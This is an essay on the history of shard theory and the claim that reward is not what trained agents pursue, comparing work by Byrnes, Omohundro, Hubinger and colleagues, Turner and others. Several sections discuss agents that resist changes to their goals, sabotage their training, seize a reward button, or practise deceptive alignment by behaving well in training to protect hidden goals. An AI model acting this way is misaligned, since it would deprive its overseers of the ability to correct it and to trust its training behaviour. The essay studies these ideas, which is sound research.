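*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021) describes an imaginary agent called DEDRA, who has a world model and makes plans but starts with no desires. A simple process, which Byrnes calls a demon, compares how much she wants something with how much reward it brings, and edits her desires to reduce the difference. If something has a desirability of 10 but brings a reward of −5, the difference is −15. At a learning rate of 0.1, its desirability falls to 8.5.

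The demon doesn't understand the world, so it credits or blames whatever DEDRA is thinking about at the time. She can therefore come to want candy or friendship without wanting reward, though she can also come to want reward if she happens to be thinking about it when it arrives.

One of the two reasons Byrnes gives for why this might be uncommon is timing. If credit goes mainly to thoughts that began just before the reward, the reward signal itself comes slightly too late to receive it. In a comment elsewhere, he guessed that the gap is about half a second, far shorter than Udell's thirty seconds.

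He calls the other reason "finders keepers". Suppose candy brings a reward of 1 and a child's brain adds half of each prediction error to the desirability of candy. The desirability rises from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75, and eventually to about 1. Years later, the child learns that candy works by causing certain signals in the brain. The idea of those signals now comes with the same reward, but the brain already expects all of it from the candy. The error is 0, so the new idea gains no appeal. Psychologists who study conditioning call this effect blocking.

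The order of learning matters here. If the child had known about both candy and the signals from the start, and the two ideas had shared the credit equally, each would have ended up at 0.5. A language model trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins is in a similar position, which is why Turner later withdrew one of his arguments. Blocking also fails if the agent happens upon a much larger reward. If direct stimulation of the circuit gave a reward of 10 when the agent expected 1, the prediction error would be 9 and learning would resume.

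Byrnes also says that when a simple sensation and an abstract concept predict reward equally well, the brain may tend to credit the sensation. This tendency may work against the world-model claim.

Byrnes concluded that nearly everyone has a weak drive towards wireheading, in that they want more reward if nothing else changes, but that hardly anyone cares only about reward. Turner reached almost the same position in 2022, expecting intelligent agents to have secondary and relatively weak values about reward. Byrnes was less sure than Turner about whether a robot would want to seize the reward button, and thought it "might or might not".

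### The texts side by side

| Claim | Cannell or Byrnes | Shard theory in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A rewarded thought becomes stronger "in a similar context as now" (Byrnes, 2021) | Rewarded decisions become more likely "in similar situations in the future" (*Reward is not the optimization target*) |
| Reinforcement | Reward changes the appeal of "whatever DEDRA is thinking about right now" (Byrnes, 2021) | Reward strengthens the thoughts that led to a friend's smile (CHAI) |
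| World model | Desires are "defined on her world-model" (Byrnes, 2021) | The baby comes to want juice that she represents but cannot see (Pope and Turner) |
| Bidding | "Amplify higher-value proposals, suppress lower-value proposals" (Byrnes, 2021) | Shards bid for plans that lead to juice or company (Pope and Turner) |
| Reward | A planning agent's aim is generally not to "maximize the reward signal" (Byrnes, 2021) | Reward is not, in general, "that-which-is-optimized by RL agents" (*Reward is not the optimization target*) |
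| Genome | A learned concept's neurons are "not at predetermined locations" (Byrnes, 2020) | The concept of death probably won't form at "a predictable neural address" (Turner) |
| Self-protection | DEDRA will by default "sabotage the demon as soon as she can" (Byrnes, 2021) | The robot leaves the button alone to keep its values (Turner) |
| Design | "Control over training" is the most natural way to control the outcome (Cannell, 2015) | A suitable reinforcement schedule could instil chosen values (Udell) |

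Byrnes's earlier writing matches shard theory most closely on the genome. He had given Turner's main argument two years earlier, and *Reward Is Not Enough* also anticipates Turner's discussion of the fear of death, giving "Don't die" as an example of a goal that evolution could not feasibly turn into a reward signal.

The reward claim is nearly as close, and Byrnes's post is a documented source for part of it. Turner's appendix quotes Byrnes's complaint that experts sometimes talk sloppily, as if agents planned to maximise future reward, though Turner thought that many experts really believed it. In the 2020 discussion of *Inner alignment in the brain*, Byrnes had already written that the cortex sets itself several contradictory goals, such as getting out of debt, which are related to reward but not fully determined by it. That July, *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (Byrnes, 2020)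 described wanting whatever the reward system rewards as a motive that an agent might develop, and compared it to hedonism.

The two writers were thinking about different algorithms, though. The designers of Byrnes's agent built in a world model, a learned prediction of reward and a planner, so he had defended the claim for a kind of system that Turner's September 2023 note excludes.

The evidence for the context claim is good but less detailed. In Byrnes's example, someone walks past an alley and remembers that it has a new ice cream shop. A burst of dopamine makes the thought more likely to return at the same place and helps it compete for attention. Turner's pizza example works much the same way. But Byrnes did not describe a person's values in general as influences that switch on and off with circumstances.

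Byrnes makes the self-protection claim more carefully than the table suggests. He would mind very much if his brainstem gradually made him stop loving his children, but not if his favourite ice cream changed from chocolate to strawberry. An agent could also come to approve of the process that edits its desires, which is what developers would want. By December 2022, Byrnes was suggesting that developers raise young AI systems in a "wirehead-proof crib" until the systems can foresee addiction. Turner had recommended the same for reward buttons that July, so by then both sides were proposing similar ideas.

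Byrnes had also described much of the process in Pope and Turner's juice story, first in a worked example in August 2021 and then in a version for the series in March 2022. In his account, a person's brain builds a world model, credit assignment marks something in it as good, and thoughts that make this thing more likely then get higher ratings. Pope and Turner add the stage before planning, in which a baby's reflexes gradually turn into plans.

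### One value function or many shards

In Byrnes's design, every thought gets a single rating, and the brain always prefers the more desirable of two available plans. In shard theory, several shards influence a shared planner. The difference is smaller than it first appears, because a single rating can still produce inner conflict. Someone may want both to get up early and to stay in bed, because getting up seems attractive when they think of finishing work by noon and unattractive when they think of the cold floor. Byrnes thought such incoherence was inevitable, since the process that edits desires doesn't check whether they agree.

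Each learned predictor predicts something that the steering subsystem can check, such as whether to flinch or salivate, so a person could have only as many predictors as there are inborn signals to train them. A juice shard is closer to the set of learned connections between the concept of juice and these predictors than to any one predictor, though the predictors may look like shards. On this reading, a shard is part of the value function, and the two theories could describe the same brain at different levels of detail, but only Byrnes's explains how the parts combine.

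The two sides disagree more about what happens to these conflicts later. Commenting on Udell's overview, Byrnes objected that an AI might make itself more coherent by erasing some of its desires, possibly including those that favour people. Turner replied that learning shapes both the shards and the way they interact, so developers could influence both. Byrnes thought the interactions would be harder to influence, because a trainer can often guess what an AI is thinking about from what the AI sees, but would need very good tools for reading its network to know when it was thinking about its own preferences.

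Byrnes also thought "values" was the wrong word for what Udell was describing, and preferred "desires" or "preferences". In 2021 he had used "desire" about as broadly as shard theorists use "shard", for everything from wanting to get out of debt to being unable to resist a cigarette.

### How much is inborn

In his summary, Lawrence Chan wrote that Byrnes's steering subsystem contains inborn social instincts and complex drives such as disgust and awe, while shard theory allows only inborn rewards, learning algorithms and a few simple reactions. Byrnes replied that this contrast was confused, because he more or less agreed with Chan's description of shard theory.

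In his example of disgust, the facial movements and feelings are inborn, but the concept is learned and differs between cultures. People also learn which situations disgust them, although some tastes and smells can trigger the reaction without learning. He had no firm view on whether people have an inborn tendency to defer to authority. Fear of someone who might beat you up could come from ordinary reinforcement learning, but he suspected that some simple inborn reactions also help to create status hierarchies. Chan added a note to the summary that links to this correction.

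The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much the inborn part contributes. In 2020 Byrnes guessed that it contains dozens to hundreds of reactions, and he suggested how a few could produce complicated emotions. One circuit might respond when a confident prediction of low reward alternates with a faint impression of higher reward. The result would be jealousy if the faint impression comes from imagining another person's experience, and a feeling of loss if it comes from a memory. Byrnes offered this only as an idea to consider.

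He also thinks one reward signal may not be enough. A young bird that sings badly needs to practise more, so practice should feel more rewarding the worse it sings, but the part of its brain that controls the notes needs more reward the better it sings. Songbirds apparently solve this with separate signals for practising and for controlling the notes. Pope and Turner's examples have only a single reward that strengthens everything responsible for it, which would not solve the bird's problem.

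### Whether an AI needs human rewards

If human kindness comes from inborn reactions, developers may need to know what those reactions are. Byrnes asked in 2020 whether an AI could be kind for the same reasons as people, and argued that researchers should answer this question before they finish working out how the cortex learns. Shard theory's supporters have been more hopeful that developers can manage without copying the human reward system. In the discussion of the main essay, they argued that developers choose what to reinforce, so they can reinforce cooperation.

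Byrnes was more specific about the risk in August 2025, when he described two opposite mistakes, which he called over-sculpting and under-sculpting an AI's desires. If training keeps editing the desires, they may come to fit the reward function too well, including its flaws. If the editing stops early, the AI keeps whatever it happened to want at that point. An agent that avoids wireheading because it foresees the effects is protecting its desires from further editing, so it risks under-sculpting.

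He still holds that trained agents mostly want things in the world that used to come just before reward, rather than reward itself. But he has pointed out that this is only somewhat reassuring. If an AI gets a reward each time someone presses a red button, the press comes just before the reward, so the AI may want the button pressed. Taking control of the button would then serve its values, unlike in Turner's trash robot example.

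Byrnes has recently tried to identify the human rewards. He has proposed an inborn drive called Approval Reward, which makes other people's approval rewarding. In the discussion of *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he said he had strong concerns that Approval Reward would not work in AGI, though he could not rule it out. When he revised the worked example in January 2026, he kept its basic sequence of a world model, credit assignment and ratings. Approval Reward concerns an earlier step that shard theory assumes. CHAI's example begins with a person's reward circuitry responding to a friend's smile, and Byrnes asks what that circuitry would have to contain.

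## Alignment arguments from 2007 to 2021

Byrnes and Cannell reached their conclusions by studying the brain. Other alignment writers reached some of the same claims from evolution, economics and machine learning. They often asked whether an agent wants what the process that produced it selects for.

### What evolution selects and what people want

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, took up this question in November 2007 in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. The title adapts a sentence by Tooby and Cosmides, the evolutionary psychologists Miller mentioned in his critique. The essay points out that a taste for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest foods fifty thousand years ago and now leads them to ice cream. Someone whose goal was to spread their genes would hardly ever eat a cookie. The taste exists because it helped people's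 ancestors reproduce, but people can have it without caring about reproduction. Yudkowsky compares this to a screwdriver, which contains no record of what its designer wanted it for.

Turner's argument is the same, with reward in place of fitness and a trained agent in place of the organism. *Reward is not the optimization target* links to Yudkowsky's essay and uses the same reasoning against an objection. The objection is that training on reward selects for agents that get a lot of it, so it should produce agents that pursue it. Turner replies that this inference is invalid, because evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing organisms that pursue fitness. Yudkowsky's essay is therefore a documented source for this step.

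Pope argued in another essay that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training. The two positions are compatible, because a single counterexample can refute a general rule even if it has little in common with AI training. But the weaker the analogy, the less we can infer from evolution about what AI training will produce.

Two days after the first essay, in *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why people don't have one overriding desire to reproduce. An animal can't work out that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter and have offspring in spring. Evolution instead produced brains that give a reward soon after eating fat, which used to correlate with reproduction. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding. Yudkowsky described the result as evolution's single goal splintering into "a thousand shards of desire".

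*Thou Art Godshatter* is also a documented source, because a July 2022 essay on what people can teach us about alignment, part of Pope and Turner's sequence, links to it. The link doesn't prove that shard theory took its name from the phrase. Yudkowsky's shards are desires that splintered over millions of years, each with its own inborn reward, whereas in shard theory a few simple rewards produce many shards within one lifetime.

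Yudkowsky's list of inborn rewards also includes helping siblings, forming strong alliances and discovering important truths. If the genome claim is right, genes could hardly reward these directly, because a circuit would first have to detect an alliance or a truth. Yudkowsky thought that genes could in principle have supplied the concept of fitness and a library of strategies for achieving it. In his view, the main reason they didn't is that evolution can't redesign a working brain from scratch. Turner's explanation would be that genes can't locate a learned concept to attach a desire to it.

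Turner's prediction depends on the difference between a planner seeking reward and a planner seeking the things that trigger it, but neither essay makes this distinction. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, for example, early humans worked out how to get "the existing reinforcers", which could mean sugar or the reward that sugar triggers.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would try to protect their goals from modification. An AI that can foresee the effects of its actions will judge a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. Suppose a robot wants only to play chess and expects to play 1,000 games a year. If someone made it enjoy checkers as well, and it split its time equally between the two, it would play 500 fewer games of chess. The robot doesn't yet care about checkers, so it sees only the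 loss and resists the change. Omohundro used a similar chess robot in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013).

The 2013 paper also describes when an agent would agree to have its goals changed. A very poor system might take on a marketer's goals for payment, and a system defeated in war would rather keep some of its original goals than be destroyed. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published version of a 2008 talk, adds an agent that makes itself value revenge, even when revenge would harm it, so that others will believe its threats.

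The talk also discusses wireheading. The chess robot probably has a register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize that count, it can raise the number without playing, but it has no reason to do so if its goal is to win games in the world. Turner's trash robot leaves the reward button alone for the same reason, and Turner says this reasoning holds for most goals "by instrumental convergence", the later name for Omohundro's idea that agents with very different goals will adopt some of the same means. The self-protection claim was therefore about fifteen years old in 2022.

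Omohundro's agent, however, has a goal from the start, and whoever writes that goal decides whether it concerns the register or the game. In shard theory, that depends on what credit assignment happened to strengthen. Omohundro also expected capable systems to remove their inner conflicts. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, and competitors can exploit such preferences. He expected this pressure to lead a system to act as if it had a single utility function.

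Self-protection is more complicated for an agent with several shards. If someone could take a drug that permanently weakened their taste for sugar, a health shard would push them towards taking it and a juice shard would push them away from it, so Omohundro's argument alone isn't enough to predict whether they would take it.

### A robot that only appears to want something

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a 2011 essay by Scott Alexander, who later wrote Slate Star Codex, describes a robot that moves forward, sweeps its surroundings with a camera and fires a laser at anything blue. Someone watching the robot would conclude that it wants to rid the world of blue. But when a projector displays a blue hologram, the robot keeps shooting at the hologram and ignores the projector. If someone fits its camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it shoots yellow things.

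Adding human-level intelligence in a separate module wouldn't change this. The robot would know that it was shooting the wrong objects and keep doing it. Alexander concluded that it was a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". Someone could still attribute a goal to the robot by adding exceptions for holograms and lenses, but he compared this to overfitting a curve.

The robot's behaviour depends on what is in front of it, which fits the context claim, and its program contains no representation of its designers' purpose. But the robot never learns, and its intelligence does not affect its laser. A shard that began as a reflex can eventually use the learner's world model to steer towards things that are out of sight.

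According to LessWrong Wiki's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)*, the next posts in the series dealt with reinforcement in animals and people, and a later one dealt with physical and mental behaviour. That later post presented Skinner's view that reinforcement affects thoughts as well as movements. Alexander had therefore presented much of shard theory's claim about reinforcement to LessWrong readers eleven years before Pope and Turner, but he did not include a planner that shards could influence.

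In the discussion of the robot, Wei Dai proposed a version that represents the world as a grid of coloured cells and plans actions that would leave none of them blue. One commenter thought it might just as well alter its camera as remove blue objects. Another thought it would choose whatever action removed blue from the world according to its current model, and would refuse an upgrade that changed its utility function. Their disagreement resembles the later one about whether Turner's robot would press the button.

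A reader of *To what degree do we have goals*, another post in the series, argued that if goals are only a convenient way of describing people, then beliefs may be too, which makes it unclear what anyone is doing when they look for the truth about the robot. This is less of a problem for shard theory because it doesn't treat values as a fiction. In principle, a researcher could find a shard in a network and remove it.

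### Bostrom's list of ways to give an AI values

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how developers could get an AI to pursue the goals they intend. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, summarises several methods, including writing the values down, breeding digital agents until some have good values, and rewarding an AI for acting well.

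Another method, which Bostrom called associative value accretion, would have an AI acquire its values in roughly the way people do. In his account, people start with a few simple preferences, such as a dislike of pain, and with inborn dispositions to acquire new preferences from experience. The method anticipates both the idea that values accumulate over a lifetime and the aim of the design claim. Bostrom didn't explain how the human machinery for acquiring values works, and he doubted that developers could easily copy it.

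Bostrom listed reinforcement learning separately from value accretion, and described it as a method in which a machine tries to maximise its reward signal. Pope and Turner in effect merged the two. They see reinforcement learning as a way for an agent to accumulate values, and trying to maximise the reward signal as only one of the things an agent might learn to do.

Bostrom also considered giving an AI simple temporary goals and replacing them once it could understand better ones. The problem, which Omohundro had raised, is that by then the AI may be capable enough to defend the temporary goals. Shard theory faces the same problem if a training schedule depends on correcting early mistakes later.

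### Minds with many parts

These agents are all unified, even if the process that produced them was not. Jan Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018) instead combined predictive processing with the view that a mind contains many parts, some of which resemble agents with different aims. Kulveit thought evolution could set these aims through older brain circuits, which he later cited against the genome claim.

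Kulveit asked what it would mean to align an AI with a person like this. The AI could try to satisfy only the combined output of the person's parts, or it could also respect the process by which the parts reach a decision. His essay anticipates the world-model claim and the idea that behaviour comes from an interaction between parts. He says much less about how a reward would create a new part, since he draws mainly on active inference.

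Kaj Sotala's series on multi-agent models of the mind, mostly published in 2019, is closer to shard theory. One post begins with a robot that, after a bad accident, sets up one subsystem to spot and avoid similar situations and another to take over in an emergency. The post uses the robot to explain Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats a person as a group of parts, some of which protect others.

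In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019), Sotala drew on Redgrave's work on the basal ganglia. He imagined someone eating at a restaurant in Jurassic Park when two velociraptors come in. Until then, the hunger system's bids to keep eating have been winning and holding back the threat system. Seeing the dinosaurs makes the threat system much more active, and its bid to run away wins. Reward strengthens the bids of systems that have led to good results, so the balance between them changes with experience.

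That covers the claims about context, reinforcement and bidding, and it appeared on the same website as the 2022 essays, three years earlier. Some of Sotala's "subagents" were little more than habits, while others had beliefs and aims of their own. Pope and Turner similarly thought that most shards were about as much like optimisers as a thermostat is. Sotala later pointed out the overlap.

The hunger and threat systems in the restaurant example are inborn, and reward only adjusts their influence, whereas in shard theory a juice shard doesn't exist until reward has built it. Sotala's parts compete over actions and for a place in consciousness, but he didn't describe them as bidding on the plans of a shared planner. He also didn't argue that trained AI systems will probably not pursue reward.

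### The training objective and the learned one

The closest predecessor of that argument was *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network, is an optimiser in this sense, and they call its objective the base objective. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is the reward. If the trained network is itself an optimiser, they call it a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective.

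Gradient descent adjusts the network towards better performance, whatever the network's own objective is, and doesn't copy the base objective into it. The paper's example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red. Suppose there are 1,000 training mazes, each with a reward of 1. A network with the objective of reaching doors can collect 1,000, and so can one with the objective of reaching red things, so the reward can't distinguish between them. If the doors later become blue and other objects are red, the first network will go to the doors and the second to the red objects.

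Turner's essay has nearly the same example. If the goal is the only red object, Turner points out, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects, so it gives no advantage to an agent that cares about the reward itself. Turner also uses the term "inner alignment", which Hubinger and colleagues introduced for the problem of matching the learned objective to the base objective. They used "outer alignment" for the problem of choosing a base objective that fits the developers' intentions.

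The paper describes how the two objectives can differ. For example, a cleaning robot might learn to want as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner. This works well in training, where the dust comes from the floor, but the robot may later find that a potted plant is a better source. The world-model claim covers this kind of mistake, since the robot has come to value something that it represents and that correlated with reward.

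Hubinger and colleagues also describe a form of self-protection, which they call deceptive alignment. If a network has goals that extend beyond the next update and understands that training will change it if it performs badly, it has a reason to behave as its trainers want until it no longer expects them to change it. Unlike Turner's robot, which protects its values by staying away from a button, a deceptive network would protect its values by collecting the reward, so a high score in training wouldn't show what its goals were.

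Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, gave an informal account of these ideas in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), which began as a summer-school talk. The essay distinguishes being optimised from optimising. Training optimises the agent by using reward to select and adjust its behaviour. The agent may in turn optimise for something, which the title calls "utility", but this need not be the reward. The essay had therefore already rejected, in 2019, the inference from "training maximises reward" to "the agent wants reward".

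Richard Ngo, then an alignment researcher, went further in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He found the terms outer and inner alignment useful, but thought they put too much weight on finding the right objective function, because an agent's motivations also depend on its training environment, its architecture and the algorithm that adjusts it. He therefore recommended treating an objective function as one of several tools for shaping motivations, rather than as a specification of the goals developers want the agent to have. Turner gave the same practical advice about reward two years later.

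Ngo was also less committed to the idea that an agent learns a single goal. He treated agency as a matter of degree and broke it down into six traits that can vary separately, including planning, coherence and the scale of an agent's goals. But he didn't propose that an agent's motivations consist of many context-dependent influences, or describe how rewards would produce those influences.

The general point had become easy to reach by October 2021. Halberstadt (2021) wrote a short post about it, *The evaluation function of an AI is not its aim*, before learning that a series on the subject already existed. It considers a much more capable version of GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text. In theory, the model could make its predictions perfect by hacking the internet so that every article was the same. Halberstadt thought this unlikely, because hacking would improve the predictions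 only once the model could do it very well, so training could not reward the first clumsy attempts.

Halberstadt concluded that an AI may have no goals, or may have goals that merely helped it score well in the past. He cited Yudkowsky on evolution and thought it was futile to search for an evaluation function that perfectly reflects what people want. Turner also told readers to stop worrying about finding objectives that are safe to maximise. A commenter on Halberstadt's post added that many systems learn only from how the score changes when their settings change, not from the score itself. The post and this comment together contain most of the reward claim, nine months before Turner published it. The post drew five comments, and nothing suggests that Turner had seen it.

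### Whether the last step was a claim or a vocabulary

| Text | Term for what training uses | What the trained system ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Base objective | A mesa-objective, if the system is an optimiser |
| Ngo | Objective function, as one tool among several | Goals that can be more or less coherent |
| Halberstadt | Evaluation function | Other goals, or none |
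| *Reward is not the optimization target* | Reinforcement schedule | Values built by past rewards, with reward at most a minor one |

The change of term in the last row is part of how Turner claimed to go beyond *Utility ≠ Reward*. His essay extends the change to error signals, such as those that trained GPT-3.

This part is mostly a change in terminology. Hubinger and colleagues can call reward an objective and still agree with Turner about every update to the network and about what the agent in the maze might do when the doors turn blue. But the terminology affects what developers work on. If an agent would get reward for pressing its own reward button, someone who thinks of reward as an objective will see the objective as faulty and try to repair it, while someone who thinks of reward as a reinforcement schedule may be content to keep the button out of reach until the agent's values have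 formed. Both plans depend on whether the agent presses the button during training.

Turner's prediction that agents probably won't strongly pursue any reward signal is more substantive. Hubinger and colleagues explained how a network could end up with the wrong objective, but left open how often this would happen and whether that objective might be reward. Turner considered reward one of the less likely objectives. In the essay, an imagined critic asks why an agent wouldn't think early on about whether putting trash away leads to reward. Turner replies that if the room is blue, the critic might as well ask why the agent wouldn't think about whether putting trash away leads to blue walls.

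The comparison works for one room but not for varied training, because the walls change from task to task while the reward stays the same. Turner noticed this too. Suppose an agent gets 100 rewards in each of ten tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets. A shard for solving mazes is strengthened 100 times, but a habit of working out what will earn a reward could help in every task and so be strengthened up to 1,000 times. Turner replied that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities. That is true, but it doesn't show which kind of agent is easier for the network to learn.

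The same example is relevant to the claim that training is more likely to produce many contextual influences than one learned goal. None of the earlier alignment texts made this claim about AI systems in that form. Hubinger and colleagues set aside networks that don't search for anything, and they expected varied tasks to favour a general search rather than a large collection of special rules. Pope and Turner expected something in between, with a general planner and many separate influences on its plans. People seem to be like that, but they also have several inborn rewards and aren't trained in anything like the way a language model is.

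Even this claim is hard to test without a limit on how complicated a goal can be. If an agent goes to the door in bright mazes and to the nearest red object in dark ones, a shard theorist will see two shards, but someone else can describe a single goal with a clause for each kind of maze, much as Alexander's readers could keep adding exceptions to the robot's hatred of blue. To choose between the descriptions, researchers would need each side to predict in advance what the agent will do in a maze that is neither bright nor dark.

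## What the authors and their critics said about priority

Turner and several researchers who had written on these questions before him argued about what was new, mostly in the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*. Their statements are useful evidence of influence, since an author has little reason to credit a source that had none. The statements are less reliable evidence of who was first, because nobody has read everything and people easily read their current understanding back into their old papers.

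### Debts the authors acknowledged

Turner begins the essay on reward by crediting many conversations with Pope, who challenged his assumptions about alignment, and says he isn't sure who came up with the idea. In one footnote he names *Utility ≠ Reward* as a predecessor, and in another he mentions several alignment researchers who had already understood the point, "perhaps not in so many words".

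Turner also credits Byrnes with having "briefly" pointed out part of the mistake, and quotes one sentence from *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. This gives Byrnes too little credit, because although the quoted sentence is an aside, the whole post is about how an agent's desires relate to the algorithm that trains it, which is also Turner's subject.

The main essay adopts Byrnes's hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch and draws on Jeff Hawkins's 2004 book *On Intelligence*, in which he argued that the cortex works mainly by prediction. Charles Foster wrote the appendix on the neuroscience. The name "shard" very probably comes from Yudkowsky's phrase about a thousand shards of desire, although he meant something different by it.

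In his 2023 interview on AXRP, Pope gave Byrnes more credit. When Filan asked why anyone should believe the theory's assumptions about the brain, Pope first cited Byrnes's fifteen-post series. He explained the salt experiment as Byrnes had, and used Byrnes's term "RL on thoughts" for rewards that depend on what a person is thinking. He said he and Turner were the main people who called themselves shard theorists, but counted Byrnes's work as closely related.

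A commenter on Miller's critique went further and called shard theory mostly "a sexy name" for Byrnes's work. That is an exaggeration, because Byrnes's design gives each thought a single rating, with no separate shards bidding on plans. Pope also thought their methods differed, since Byrnes starts from the brain's mechanisms, while Pope looks to the brain for general principles of reinforcement learning that developers could use.

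The authors acknowledged gaps in their reading. Turner hadn't yet read much evolutionary psychology, and the main essay leaves open whether philosophers already had its definition of value. When the authors don't mention a predecessor, then, they may not have known of the earlier work. Turner asked Ngo, for instance, whether anyone outside alignment had ever made the essay's points, some of which psychologists such as Thorndike and Allport had made many decades earlier.

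### Whether the 2019 paper already contained the point

Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, thought its basic idea and Turner's were the same, and asked what he was missing. Turner replied that the improbability of wireheading was only half his point. The other half was that a reward function and a utility function are different kinds of thing, whereas the paper consistently calls reward an objective.

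Van Merwijk answered with two descriptions of training. In both, reward affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations that the network already contains, and it doesn't encode the network's goal. The only difference is that reward is an objective in the first description and not in the second. He could see no difference in what happens to the network. Turner compared calling reward an objective to calling a blue cake red. He also asked where the paper had described how reward reinforces computations, since most of its arguments seemed to him to be about which systems training selects.

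Van Merwijk gave his best answer in a much later reply about the paper's deceptive network, which behaves well so that training won't change its goal. Good behaviour can protect that goal only if training strengthens whatever the network was already doing when it scored well. Van Merwijk therefore considered reinforcement "completely core" to the argument about deception, though he admitted that the paper hadn't explained this well. Turner accepted that the paper's writers had understood the mechanism, at least implicitly, but said he would have written the paper differently.

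Van Merwijk is right that the argument depends on this mechanism. But readers have to infer this, so the paper is better evidence of what its writers understood than of what they communicated.

Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, claimed more broadly that it had been "extremely explicit" that nobody knows how to train an agent to pursue a specified reward, and that by 2022 most serious alignment researchers understood the distinction. He also defended the word "objective" on the grounds that designers often write a reward function to express what they want, and that an agent like AIXI would maximise it. Turner replied that AIXI and other planners with a built-in goal were exceptions, and that the label had led later discussion in a strange direction.

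The two groups also disagreed about substance, not just terminology. Pope told AXRP that shard theory made him less worried about this kind of deception. He imagined a person whose deepest wish is for more geese in the world. Pope thought this person would have made a mistake somewhere if they took a lot of cocaine for the reward in order to keep their values stable.

Pope's example works when the reward is unrelated to the person's plans. Van Merwijk's account of deception suggests a reply for other cases. If a network reasons that it should do its assigned task to protect a hidden goal, reward strengthens that reasoning too. Both sides accept that reward strengthens existing computations, but they predict different behavior from a capable system.

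### Ngo and Shah

Richard Ngo had a milder complaint. Turner's essay strongly reminded him of a change in his own thinking that he had tried to explain in *AGI safety from first principles*, and he said he had once made the mistake himself. But he thought Turner had overstated the point and the number of people who still missed it, including in mainstream reinforcement learning.

Ngo particularly objected to a line in the original essay saying that there is "only an inner alignment problem". He argued that even if what ultimately matters is how an agent thinks, better rewards are one of the few ways developers can influence that. For example, if they reward an agent for lying, they will tend to get a less honest agent. Turner agreed with this common-sense version of the argument but doubted that anyone knew how more elaborate improvements to a reward would affect an agent's thinking. The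 line now refers to "only one question", which is how to grow good cognition inside the agent.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, supported Turner on the facts. He also often explained the point to others. In his experience, people understood it but hadn't applied it to some of their other reasoning about alignment. He was less convinced that calling reward a base objective was wrong, though he thought he might agree once he understood Turner's reasons.

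Shah's observation explains how Hubinger and Turner could both be right. Hubinger described what researchers would say if asked directly, while Turner described what they wrote while thinking about something else.

### Turner's test for an earlier statement

Turner told van Merwijk that he would think his points less novel, and attribute more of the difference to terminology, if he found several comments that clearly explained how reward builds up computations in a network. The comments had to predate his essay and come from people he hadn't influenced. He knew of only one, which Wei Dai had written a few years earlier.

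Turner recalled this comment but did not give its date or wording. Without the text, it cannot be used as evidence for or against him. Dai's comment under the 2022 essay, about an agent that becomes curious about its reward, is a different one.

Even without Dai's comment, there are many texts to test. Turner asked for comments, but an essay or report should count at least as much. One reader of his essay pointed to *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. One section is titled "Reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents". Drexler wrote that in systems that learn many tasks, rewards serve "not as sources of value to agents, but as signals that guide training".

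Ngo's 2020 text comes almost as close. In it, he treated the objective function as one tool among several, and the most powerful because "samples drawn from it shape that agent's motivations and cognition". When Ngo quoted this passage to him, Turner agreed with it but thought it too mild to correct the mistakes he saw.

| Earlier text | Does reward change how the learner thinks? | Can the learner end up wanting something else? |
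|---|---|---|
| *Risks from Learned Optimization*, 2019 | Implied by the argument about deception | Yes |
| Drexler, 2019 | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
| Ngo, 2020 | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
| Byrnes, 2021 | Yes, with a step-by-step mechanism | Yes |
| Halberstadt, 2021 | Partly | Yes |

Nothing suggests that any of these writers got the idea from Turner. Several people had already written that reward shapes a learner without defining what it wants, so Turner was not the first to state the general idea. He moved some way towards this view himself. When he reread *Utility ≠ Reward*, he was "pleasantly surprised" by Mikulik's handling of the subject, and thought it more likely that at least some people had understood it.

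Turner's claim to priority is stronger if a predecessor must have described the mechanism. He challenged van Merwijk to name anyone else who reasoned openly about which computations a reward strengthens. Byrnes is the only clear example in the table, and his agent had a built-in planner, unlike the systems Turner was mainly considering. But Turner later withdrew his original description of the mechanism.

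The test doesn't cover Turner's prediction that trained agents probably won't strongly pursue any reward signal, so someone can accept everything in the table and still expect the opposite.

### Who made the point understood

Turner's essay helped one reviewer understand an idea that had been in print for years. The reviewer had first met the subject through the 2019 paper and popular accounts of it. They could repeat terms like "base optimizer" and "mesa-optimizer" but remained confused. Some months later, the essay made the idea "click", partly because it replaced the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which removed the suggestion of pleasure.

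The essay also reached a large audience by the standards of the field. On the sequence page by Pope and colleagues, it has 127 comments and a vote score of 378, while the essay on the genome has 54 comments and a score of 95. Halberstadt's post had received five comments. These figures don't show how well readers understood the essay, but they suggest that more people had a chance to learn from it.

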